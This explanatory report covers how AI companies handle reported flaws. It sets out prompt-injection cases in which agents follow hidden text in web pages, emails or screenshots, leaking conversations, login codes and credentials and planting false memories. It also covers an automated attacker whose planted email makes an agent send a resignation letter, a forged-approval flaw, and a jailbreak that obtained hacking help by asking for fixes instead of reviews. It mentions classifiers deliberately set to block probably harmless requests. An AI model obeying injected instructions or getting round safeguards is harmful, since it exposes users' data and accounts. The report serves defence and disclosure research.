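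OpenAI had faced a simpler form of this leak two years earlier. In April 2023 the security researcher Johann Rehberger told the company that an attacker could make ChatGPT display an image whose web address contained parts of the user's conversation. The browser would load the image automatically, sending that data to the attacker. Rehberger described the leak publicly in May. OpenAI left it unfixed until December, when it began checking image addresses before displaying the images. Shortly before that, Rehberger had demonstrated the leak again with a customised version of ChatGPT.

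ChatGPT's Mac app, released in 2024, lacked OpenAI's check. Rehberger used this gap to build an attack that planted false entries in ChatGPT's long-term memory and kept sending the user's conversations to an outside server. OpenAI updated the app in September 2024.

Filtering outputs has an advantage over blocking prompts as a defense against jailbreaks, because an attacker can word a request for a dangerous recipe in many ways, but a useful answer has to contain the recipe. Attackers have responded by disguising the answer or splitting the request into pieces that look harmless. These were the two kinds of attack that still worked against Anthropic's first classifiers. The company's redesigned system checks each answer together with its question. Anthropic also turned to a new classifier after the 2026 jailbreak report about Claude Fable 5.

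Developers can retrain the model itself by showing it many examples of an attack along with the right response, hoping it will learn to resist similar attacks. A retrained model may resist a reworded attack that would get past a blocklist. However, retraining takes longer than changing a filter and can make the model too likely to refuse innocent requests. It also makes the next attack less likely to succeed but doesn't guarantee that it will fail. Gruss told Goldman that a lasting fix would take either better models or a different design for the applications around them.

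Some companies can't retrain the vulnerable model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, hosts agents that its customers build with models of their choice. If one of those models is easy to trick, AWS can change only the system around it.

### Taking features away

A company can also remove or restrict a feature. In February 2023, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose had a two-hour conversation with Microsoft's Bing Chat and asked it to imagine a hidden "shadow self". The chatbot eventually told him that it was in love with him and that he should leave his wife and be with it instead. The newspaper published the story on February 16. The next day Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 a day, saying that very long conversations could confuse the model.

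Roose's article can't be the only reason Microsoft limited chat length, because the company had already written on February 15 that conversations of 15 or more questions tended to go wrong. But the limit was far tighter than that observation required, which looks like a response to bad publicity. Users complained, and on February 21 Microsoft raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day. It kept raising them in the following months.

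Microsoft's cap on the length of Bing chats was quick to impose and probably prevented many strange conversations. It did not stop prompt injection, which needs only one question. In March 2023, with the cap in place, Bing still followed a hidden note on Mark Riedl's web page telling it to describe him as a time travel expert.

In 2026, Anthropic made a similar but narrower cut to what Claude's page-reading tool could do. Customers are less willing to lose a whole capability when they bought the product for it, so companies often keep the feature and ask the user to approve each use.

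Requiring a user's approval protects them only if the software checks that the approval came from them. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported that four research teams had broken AI agents in four ways over about ten days in July 2026. One of them, the firm Manifold Security, examined Claude for Chrome, a browser assistant that waits for a click before starting any of nine built-in tasks. The assistant never checked that a person had clicked, so any other extension in the same browser could forge the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, or critical for users who had turned on a mode that lets Claude act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently.

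Anthropic could prevent forged approval clicks without changing the model. But code can't keep people who see dozens of approval requests a day from approving them without reading.

### Limiting what an agent can reach

Willison calls the conditions for data theft "the lethal trifecta": an agent has access to private data, reads text an attacker may have written, and can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, even if the model still obeys the attacker. Limiting access is therefore the only one of the five remedies that doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

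The drawback of these limits is that useful agents tend to need all three capabilities. An email assistant has to read private mail, some of it from strangers, and people want it to write replies. Limits work better for narrow jobs. In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib, of the browser maker Brave, asked whether a browser needs the power to open a user's email and send messages when the user only wants a summary of a Reddit discussion.

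In July 2025, Brave was building its own AI agent and compared it with Perplexity's Comet. Brave hid instructions in a Reddit comment, then asked Comet to summarise the page. Comet looked up the user's email address, opened the user's Gmail account to read a one-time login code, and posted both as a reply on Reddit. An attacker could have used them to take over the user's Perplexity account.

Brave reported the attack to Perplexity on July 25. Perplexity issued a fix two days later, but Brave found it incomplete the next day. On August 11, Brave told Perplexity it would publish in a week. Its final test on August 13 suggested that the vulnerability was fixed, and it published on August 20. Later testing showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, so Brave reported it again.

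In October, Brave published a variant of the attack that used faint text in screenshots. Willison noted that it was unclear from Brave's post whether the affected companies had fixed the new bugs. In August, Chaikin and Sahib had recommended structural changes, including a separate mode for agents and a required confirmation before any email is sent. Perplexity's first fix took two days and is unlikely to have included these changes.

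### "Expected and documented behavior"

A company can also reply that the product works as intended. AWS gave this answer in October 2026 to Zenity Labs, a security research team that had spent most of a year reporting weaknesses in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the AWS service for running AI agents.

*AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes Zenity's attack of the same name. The researchers built a simple agent on AgentCore and sent it a chat message asking it to collect its own temporary AWS credentials and send them to a server that Zenity controlled. The agent complied. The credentials also worked outside AgentCore, and they carried a default set of permissions, called a role, that covered every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region. With them, Zenity could download other agents' source code, read private conversations and collect passwords for connected services.

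The researchers could also write false entries into other agents' long-term memory, instructing them to consult an attacker's web page before each answer. Unlike stolen credentials, which expire after some hours, these entries last until somebody notices them.

The finding involved both an agent that was easy to trick and permissions that were far too broad. Zenity reported the credential access on December 25, 2025, and the role on January 12, 2026. AWS handled the two reports very differently.

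On February 14, AWS moved AgentCore to a stricter version of the service that hands out credentials. Callers now need a session token first, which defeats simple attempts to fetch the credentials, though an agent that can run arbitrary commands could in principle still request a token. On February 25, AWS told Zenity that it was working on the root cause. In April, it closed the first report as "informative", which usually means a company has noted the information but does not consider it a vulnerability. The role was unchanged when Zenity checked on June 22. By September 29, AWS had narrowed it considerably, so agents could no longer call each other, read each other's private conversations or open the store of passwords. Zenity published on October 8, and AWS told reporters that the research described "expected and documented behavior".

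AWS had already heard about broad permissions from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 reported on November 17, 2025 that the AgentCore starter toolkit, which sets up new agents for customers, created roles that let one agent reach all the others. AWS added a warning to its documentation that the default roles were for development and testing, and told Unit 42 that customers "should never" use them in production.

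AWS's position has some merit. Cloud companies have long shared security work with their customers, and a customer who reads the manual can write a role with fewer permissions. Restricting the default role may also break agents that rely on it. But people choose a starter toolkit because they don't want to write roles, so many will keep whatever it creates. AWS also later removed most of the dangerous permissions, which is odd if they were fine for their purpose.

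AWS doesn't reject every report about AgentCore. Its August 4 bulletin, *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), announced a flaw that let a logged-in user run an agent's tools directly, bypassing the model and its accompanying security controls. That flaw was an input-checking error, a familiar type of bug that was clearly AWS's responsibility. The role was a design choice, and when a design choice causes harm, the vendor can argue that the customer should have chosen differently.

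### Did publication make the difference?

Here are the dated cases together. "Variant" covers both a repeat of the same attack and a new route to the same result.

| Case | Reported | Published | What changed | Variant afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat, long conversations | No private report | February 16, 2023 | Limit of five questions per conversation, February 17, 2023 | Yes, hidden web text still worked in March 2023 |
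| ChatGPT image leak | April 2023 | May 2023 | Check on image addresses, December 2023 | Yes, in the Mac app, 2024 |
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | June 11, 2025 | First fix April 2025, finished in May | Yes, another leak, October 2025 |
| Hidden instructions, Comet | July 25, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | First fix July 27, 2025 | Yes, within weeks |
| Broad roles, AgentCore (Unit 42) | November 17, 2025 | 2026 | Warning in the documentation | Yes, Zenity used similar permissions |
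| AgentCorruption, AgentCore (Zenity) | December 25, 2025 and January 12, 2026 | October 8, 2026 | Credentials harder to get, February 2026; narrower role by September 29 | None known |

In the October 2025 Copilot leak, researcher Adam Logue hid the stolen data behind a link in a diagram. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack needed the victim to click. Microsoft responded by making links in such diagrams unclickable, another fix that closed only one route for data to leave.

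Publication does not seem to be the main cause of fixes. In every case in the table except Bing Chat and the ChatGPT image leak, the vendor made its main changes before the finder published anything. The two exceptions are mixed evidence, since Microsoft acted within a day of the article about Bing, but OpenAI took about seven months after the image leak became public.

Vendors may still have been working to avoid embarrassment. Two days after Brave told Perplexity it would publish, Brave found the vulnerability apparently fixed, as we would expect if deadlines work. But Perplexity had also produced its first fix in two days, before Brave gave notice, and nobody outside the company knows whether the second fix came before or after that notice.

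AWS's reason for changing the role is less clear. On June 22, 2026, the day Zenity found the role unchanged, Torkura published *AgentCore or AgentSore* (2026), a practical demonstration of how an attacker could exploit it. AWS narrowed the role sometime in the next 14 weeks. The dates are consistent with AWS reacting to Torkura, preparing for Zenity's publication, or finishing work it had begun in February.

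Private reporting did not guarantee a fast fix. After private reports, Perplexity made a first fix in two days and Microsoft in about three months, while AWS took between five and nine months to narrow the role. The clearer benefit was that customers were not exposed to a published attack in the meantime, as with EchoLeak, which Aim held back until Microsoft had finished fixing it.

None of these cases has a known victim, so they can't show how companies respond to actual harm. They do offer limited evidence of how companies respond to proof that harm is possible. Rehberger first told OpenAI about false memories in May 2024, and OpenAI closed the report as a safety issue, not a security vulnerability, according to Dan Goodin of Ars Technica. Rehberger then built the version that continuously copied a user's conversations, and OpenAI issued a partial fix. The PHP Foundation also did a sudden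 burst of work once it had a working exploit. AgentCore is a counterexample, since AWS knew in January how much the role could access and had not changed it by late June.

A better predictor of speed in this small group is whether the vendor accepts the problem as its own and can fix it easily. Microsoft could cap conversations by changing a number on its servers. EchoLeak was clearly Microsoft's responsibility, but several teams had to repair several layers. Narrowing the AgentCore role was technically simple, but AWS considered it the customer's job and may have worried about breaking working agents. This explanation is partly a guess about motives, and others could fit the same outcomes.

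The two fastest responses, Bing's cap and Perplexity's first fix, left the underlying weakness in place. The slowest, the narrower AgentCore role, was probably the most thorough, because it limits the damage from attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Publication seems to matter more for making fixes thorough than for prompting a first response, because outsiders can then retest the repair and look for the same mistake elsewhere, as Brave did with Comet.

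Six cases can't settle this. Somebody chose to publish each one, and the finders supplied most of the dates. Companies also fix flaws they never mention, and those fixes might be the fastest. Arora and colleagues were able to compare many software flaws and adjust for severity and vendor. A similar study of AI flaws would need companies to release the dates they received and closed reports, including reports they rejected.

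### Companies that attack their own models

The leading laboratories now look for attacks themselves instead of waiting for outsiders to send them. OpenAI described its method in December 2025, two months after it released ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent. It used reinforcement learning to train a language model to attack the agent, rewarding the model when an attempt succeeded. The attacker writes a hidden instruction, tries it in a simulator, and uses the agent's reasoning and actions to improve the next attempt. This gives it an advantage over outside attackers, who don't normally see the agent's reasoning.

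In one example, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the planted email and sent the user's boss a letter of resignation instead. OpenAI said the attacker had found strategies that appeared neither in its tests with human experts nor in outside reports. It retrained the agent on the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it. OpenAI went from discovery to patch without a public exploit, but it said prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

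Anthropic uses automated attackers as well as the human testers who attacked its classifiers. The documentation for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, covers tests in which automated attackers adapt their attempts to the model's responses. Google DeepMind described a similar system for Gemini in 2025 and stressed that a defence may stop a fixed list of known attacks but fail against an attacker who adapts to it.

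Public demonstrations can't have inspired the basic idea of using one language model to find attacks on another. In February 2022, ten months before DAN and before any chatbot had a mass audience, Ethan Perez and colleagues at DeepMind had one model write test questions for another and uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies.

Demonstrations more plausibly influenced what the companies look for. The early automated tests concentrated on what a chatbot might say. Tests from 2025 and 2026 include what an agent might do after reading a stranger's text, an attack that Greshake and others had by then shown in public many times. Sahib goes further in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, saying that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations in Atlas. OpenAI may well have read them, but its earlier browsing agent, Operator, already asked users to confirm important actions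 in January 2025, six months before Brave reported anything to Perplexity. Sahib also has an interest in the claim, as a Brave employee whose own research is at issue.

Automated attackers can also miss vulnerabilities, because they pursue goals that engineers set inside a simulation that engineers built. An automated attacker targeting an AgentCore agent could have discovered that the agent would give away its credentials. It would have discovered that those credentials gave access to every other agent in the account only if the test included those agents and their permissions.

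## Which AI flaws companies agree to receive and pay for

Companies depend on outsiders to find flaws that their own tests miss. Many publish a policy listing which products outsiders may test, which kinds of flaw are "in scope" and what a valid report earns. A programme that pays for reports is called a bug bounty. The policy also affects which flaws become public, because someone whose finding the company won't accept has little to lose by posting it.

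Google (2023), for example, published criteria for reports of flaws in its AI products. It accepts reports of prompt injections that secretly change something in another person's account. It doesn't accept reports of jailbreaks that produce offensive text "in your own session" or of harmful answers that are already available online, and it has a separate feedback channel for complaints about content.

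A student who gets a chatbot to say something appalling can therefore report it through the feedback channel, which pays nothing, or post a screenshot that may reach thousands of people. If the student finds a way into other users' email, Google may pay for the report, which gives the student a reason to keep quiet until the flaw is fixed. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a forum post in favour of paying for reports of safety flaws, notes that many people already look for such flaws and share them on Twitter for fun.

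### What 264 companies accept

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) is the first systematic study of how companies' policies on reporting flaws treat AI. It covers 264 companies from the product lists of the market research firm Gartner, in nine categories ranging from model developers to makers of coding assistants. The researchers looked for each company's policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and in security.txt, a standard file that explains how to report a flaw. They also compared the policies with 320 recorded incidents and with academic articles (260 according to the abstract, 359 according to the methods section).

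The study found no reporting channel, not even an email address, at 96 companies (36%). Another 40% ran a paid bounty, 16% had a policy for accepting reports but didn't pay, and 8% gave only a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws. Model developers mentioned them most often, at 48%. Among data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel.

A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover AI flaws. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, patched a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code, although its policy didn't mention AI.

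Piao and colleagues divided the AI passages in the 48 policies into 422 units and sorted them by theme. Two of them sorted a random 100 separately and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (this measure discounts agreement by chance, and 1 is perfect). They then counted how often the policies placed each type of flaw in or out of scope. These are some of the counts:

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
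|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Actions without authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (stealing a model's design or parameters) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

The sample is so small that if one more company had accepted jailbreaks instead of rejecting them, the acceptance rate would have risen from 27% to 36%. These counts also omit the conditions that companies attach. For example, Google accepts model extraction only if the attacker recovers the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model. A copy that behaves almost identically doesn't qualify, though it might be nearly as useful to a competitor.

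Only 33 bounty programs published what they paid for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices as for other software, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable ones, and four paid less. None offered more for an AI flaw than for the worst conventional flaw.

### Why most companies exclude jailbreaks

Explaining why they excluded AI flaws, eight companies said that the flaw had no demonstrated impact, seven that the model was behaving as expected, five that nobody could reproduce the result reliably, four that the risk was low and two that they couldn't patch it. On jailbreaks in particular, Google said that they affect only the user's own session and that fully preventing them "may be completely infeasible". Google also said that abuse risks are often inherent to product features.

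OpenAI gave a similar reason when it launched its bounty in 2023. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* quoted the company as saying that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed".

That is equally true of prompt injection, which policies accepted in 10 of 14 mentions. Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking more in who gets hurt, since it usually harms a customer. But the argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session fails when the jailbroken answer helps that user hurt somebody else.

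Anthropic has made an exception for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons, first offering up to $15,000 for them. It later raised the maximum to $25,000 for a test of its classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*).

The number of jailbreaks is probably another reason, though companies seldom give it. Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts from a single year. The *Program Scope* for 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in generative AI, lists a starting price of $500. At that price the collection would have cost about $700,000, more than the roughly $430,000 Google had paid for AI flaws of every kind by October 2025. The actual total would be lower, because many of the prompts were variants of each other and bounties normally pay only the first finder, but someone would still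 have to read every prompt.

### Did publicity make companies accept more flaws?

Piao and colleagues also used the Internet Archive and the platforms' change logs to date 205 AI-related policy changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when Tripadvisor declared its AI product out of scope.

The dates when companies began accepting reports of each flaw offer a rough test of the effect of publicity. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no company in the sample explicitly accepted such reports until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay for prompt injection was only a year. According to the study, the software company Asana accepted reports of it in 2020, after academics showed in 2019 that strings of odd text could manipulate a language model's output. Publicity seems a plausible explanation for the difference, because model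 extraction is hard to show in a screenshot.

The Asana date is doubtful, though. The paper gives both June 2020 and March 2020. Both are more than two years before ChatGPT, so the screenshots of 2022 and 2023 can't have prompted the policy. Both are also hard to reconcile with the policy's reported wording, "Special note on prompt injection", because Willison coined that term only in September 2022. Without Asana, a safer date is October 2023, when Google's criteria included prompt injection. That still leaves a delay of 13 months after the attack was named.

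A bigger problem is that Google's 2023 criteria covered model theft and prompt injection in the same table, so Google did not respond to one faster than the other. The delays differ because academics had discovered model extraction years earlier, when few companies had a valuable language model to steal or a chatbot to attack. The rush to release AI products after ChatGPT could explain why both entered the policy together. Government pressure may also have contributed, since three of the most active companies said they followed frameworks such as the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments.

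Jailbreaks are the clearest evidence against publicity being the main reason companies accept reports of a flaw. They had been widely shared on social media since December 2022, yet only 3 of the 11 mentions of jailbreaks put them in scope, compared with 9 of the 10 mentions of model extraction. Companies seem most willing to pay for flaws that threaten their customers' accounts or their own property. Publicity may still have affected when they wrote their AI rules.

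Piao and colleagues warn that their comparisons with research and incidents are less precise than the rest of the study. A company may have accepted a type of flaw under its general rules long before naming it, or dealt with it through internal testing that outsiders can't see.

### The harms that policies leave out

For comparison with real events, Piao and colleagues used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures that relies heavily on press reports. They extracted 1,130 incidents up to December 2024 and linked 320 (319 in one passage of the paper) to companies in their sample. Toxic content and false or misleading information made up 47% of these incidents, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems.

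The 47% figure is uncertain because the paper elsewhere gives 41% for a group that also includes discrimination and so should be larger. Either way, content problems made up a large share of the incidents but only a small part of what companies agreed to receive. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err) were each less than 10% of incidents, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft gave them a lot of attention in their policies.

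Bounties are suited to separate, fixable faults, so this mismatch doesn't mean that companies are paying for the wrong things. A company can't fix a model's tendency to make things up by paying for reports of each false statement. Piao and colleagues recommend tracking content problems through dedicated reporting channels and letting outside researchers study the data, but they don't ask companies to include these problems in their bounty programs.

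The incident counts are also biased towards what people can see. A false claim about an election attracts reporters, while a company may never learn that somebody copied its model, or may fix the flaw without telling anyone. Each incident also counts equally, whether it was a rude reply or ruined someone's life. The database is therefore stronger evidence that content problems are common than that they do more harm than theft.

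### What the labs have changed since August 2025

Google launched a separate AI bounty in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the top reward of $20,000 is for attacks that change a victim's account or data in a flagship product such as Gemini. Extracting a model's parameters also qualifies. Bonuses for good reports can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

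Jailbreaks remain out of scope. Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025), in *How we're securing the AI frontier*, say that content problems are better reported through the feedback tool inside each product because it records the user's context and the model version, which Google's staff need to diagnose them. That makes sense for engineering, but the tool gives jailbreakers no incentive to keep their screenshots private.

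AI is still a small part of Google's spending on bounties. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports more than $17 million in rewards across all programmes that year. At an invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025, Google received over 70 reports and paid more than $400,000 in rewards. If the $430,000 total that Google announced in October includes that event, nearly all the money went to selected researchers over a few days, and the open programme had paid very little.

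OpenAI has moved further from its 2023 position. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that don't count as conventional security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The program covers attacks in which a stranger's text hijacks a user's agent, if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves engineers from chasing results they can't reproduce, but it excludes attacks that usually fail and are still dangerous when sent to many people.

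Quinn reported that the programme offered up to $7,500 for safety flaws at launch, compared with up to $100,000 for security flaws under OpenAI's conventional bounty. OpenAI can transfer reports between the two, so a finder's reward may depend heavily on which team takes the case.

OpenAI's public safety programme also excludes jailbreaks, but the company pays for the most serious ones privately. In July 2026 it made its biology bounty permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants must be accepted and then sign a non-disclosure agreement.

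In November, OpenAI raised its conventional bug bounty rewards. *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a core product now earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses. High-quality reports earn extra. OpenAI said that a reliable proof of concept helps engineers isolate the bug and see what it can do, which matches the PHP Foundation's experience with a working exploit. Researchers can now earn good money from a convincing demonstration without making it public.

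Anthropic closed its unpaid disclosure programme in May 2026 and directed reports to its paid bounty (Anthropic, 2026). It also takes reports of cyber jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5 through the bounty platform HackerOne.

0DIN buys jailbreaks that the model's developer won't pay for, but it has become more selective. It now accepts attacks on agents, which it considers more damaging, and requires a jailbreak to work against at least two of the boundaries in its tests.

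Larger rewards also attract more bad reports, which AI has made easy to write. In July 2026, GitHub split its bounty program into public and private schemes after a flood of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Private schemes save staff time, but they may make it harder for newcomers to get their reports considered, including some who have found real flaws.

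### Legal protection and silence

Someone who tests a company's system without permission risks a lawsuit or prosecution. Many policies therefore include a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI but only 18% of the others. The policies that mentioned AI were also more complete in nearly every respect, and about twice as likely to commit the company to a response time, so concern about AI may not explain the gap.

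A company's safe harbour covers only what the company promises, and it can't bind a prosecutor or another company whose systems the test touches. Jailbreaking raises a further question, because a tester may have to break the product's usage rules without gaining unauthorised access to any system. HackerOne's records have separate fields for general and AI safe harbours. When Anthropic closed its unpaid programme, its record listed the general safe harbour but had no entry for the AI one. The empty field is weak evidence about what Anthropic would do, but it leaves a cautious researcher unsure whether jailbreaking is protected.

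Companies usually want finders to keep quiet about a flaw in return for accepting a report. OpenAI (2025) asks finders not to publicise a flaw while it works on a fix, and says it will then agree a timeline for disclosure with them. Under the same policy, jailbreaks and hallucinations don't get CVE numbers, and flaws on OpenAI's own servers, where ChatGPT runs, generally don't either. For many flaws in ChatGPT, the finder's own article may therefore be the only public record, and a finder who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may not be able to write one.

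### One report for many companies

Even people willing to report a flaw may not know where to send the report. A flaw in an AI application may come from a model that another company built, and a universal jailbreak may work on several companies' models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe researchers who asked them where to report flaws affecting several developers. Often, the researchers had to fill in several forms. According to the paper, this confusion contributes to a culture in which people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly.

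Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security agencies and incident databases. Only three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields for OpenAI's security bounty to 53 for a system run by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Few systems gave guidance on sexual images of children, which can be illegal even to possess or to submit as evidence.

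Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. People who report flaws wanted short forms, while those who receive the reports wanted enough detail to reproduce the problem. An engineer who knows only that a flaw affects "Claude", for example, can't tell which version was involved or whether the user reached it through Anthropic's website or another company's product.

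FLARE-AI, an open-source system for reporting AI flaws, first asks whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which further questions appear. Reporters must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. If the flaw involves child sexual abuse material, the system takes the report out of the normal process and directs the reporter to the proper authorities. Otherwise, it produces one machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or direct to recipients chosen from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store the report itself.

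Security researchers tested early versions of the form by filing real flaws they had found, and their complaints led to changes. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system brings in more reports or speeds up fixes. They acknowledge that attackers could target a service that handles unpatched flaws. A shared form can't make a company pay for a jailbreak that its policy excludes, but it removes one excuse for posting the jailbreak without reporting it.

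Companies and coordinators also said in the consultation that they need to know whether the finder has already published the flaw, or is about to, when deciding which reports to deal with first. Only two of the 12 systems, Google's and CERT/CC's, included this question.

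## How a jailbreak report led to US export controls on Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest model, and Amazon privately told Anthropic. Under coordinated disclosure, a fix and then publication would have followed. But Amazon's chief executive also told the US government, which a day later imposed export controls so severe that Anthropic switched the model off worldwide. Nolan reported in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) that this was the first time the United States had used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in public use.

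### From release to shutdown

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks without human help. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. Through a programme called Glasswing, it gave Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms, including Amazon, and then to about 40 more, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools.

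On Tuesday, June 9, Anthropic released a new model in two versions. Mythos 5, which had fewer restrictions, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public, with safety classifiers to block dangerous help with hacking. Anthropic had doubled the staff working on these safeguards in the month before launch, and had deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and nobody had objected.

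*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials during a call about another subject. They suggested that he tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Jassy told Bessent that day, and also said he was concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' leading models.

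The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both versions down, with no details of the threat. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

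The letter required Anthropic to get government approval before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. US export rules treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export, so the requirement also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

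Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington that weekend, but the talks were deadlocked by Tuesday. On June 26 the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 became publicly available again on July 1.

### Which jailbreak officials acted on

Another claimed jailbreak of Fable 5 was circulating online that week. Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous hacker known for jailbreaking AI models, posted screenshots of answers on subjects such as hacking and explosives, and what were supposedly the model's confidential instructions. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems.

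Fairly strong evidence suggests that officials acted on Amazon's private report, not on Pliny's posts. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the White House on technology, said the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which fits Amazon much better than Pliny, an anonymous hacker. Anthropic, in its timeline, and the sources who spoke to Axios and Fortune also named the Amazon report.

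Amazon may not have been the only influence. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* mentions reports that jailbreak claims from Amazon and "another cybersecurity researcher" had alarmed the administration. The article doesn't name the researcher, who could have been Pliny. Axios also reported that at least five other companies called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, but not what the companies said.

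Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 was released. The government had approved 111 more organisations for access to Mythos, but Anthropic later added about 50 others. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. Nolan also cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a China-linked group had already used Amazon's jailbreak. Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House had never raised it.

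Amazon's report appears to have triggered action that part of the government already favoured. It did not need publicity to do so, because Jassy could speak directly to the Treasury Secretary. Pliny's screenshots were public, but there is no good evidence that they changed the decision.

### What the researchers had done

Amazon's report stayed private, so much of what outsiders know about it comes from Katie Moussouris, a vulnerability disclosure specialist who runs Luta Security. Anthropic gave Moussouris a copy and asked for an opinion. According to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers collected open-source code with known flaws and wrote new code with deliberate flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, a less capable Claude model, to review the code for security issues. Fable 5 refused, but it fixed the code when they asked it to do that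 instead.

A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so the repaired code can show an attacker where the original was weak. The researchers then used several manual steps to turn the models' output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that in one case the model produced code that showed how to exploit a flaw. This code may have been one of the test scripts, since one way to test a repair is to try the attack it should stop.

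### Whether it was serious

Sacks gave the administration's side in a June 13 post on X, described in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. He said that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls after Amodei refused. He also argued that Anthropic had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way around the safeguards minor.

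Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous for the public and that the classifiers made Fable 5 safe to release. Officials who believed both statements had good reason to be alarmed by a flaw in the classifiers.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak did not lead to anything dangerous. It had said at launch that people would probably find some jailbreaks, and had designed its safeguards to keep them narrow or make them hard to produce. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit.

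These tests are the best public evidence about the report's severity. They suggest that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers almost nothing new, but the demonstration used code with flaws that weaker models could find. Officials feared that the same request would make Fable 5 reveal flaws that only a Mythos-class model could find, and no public account describes a test of that. Trying the technique on much harder code would have been the most direct way to settle the dispute.

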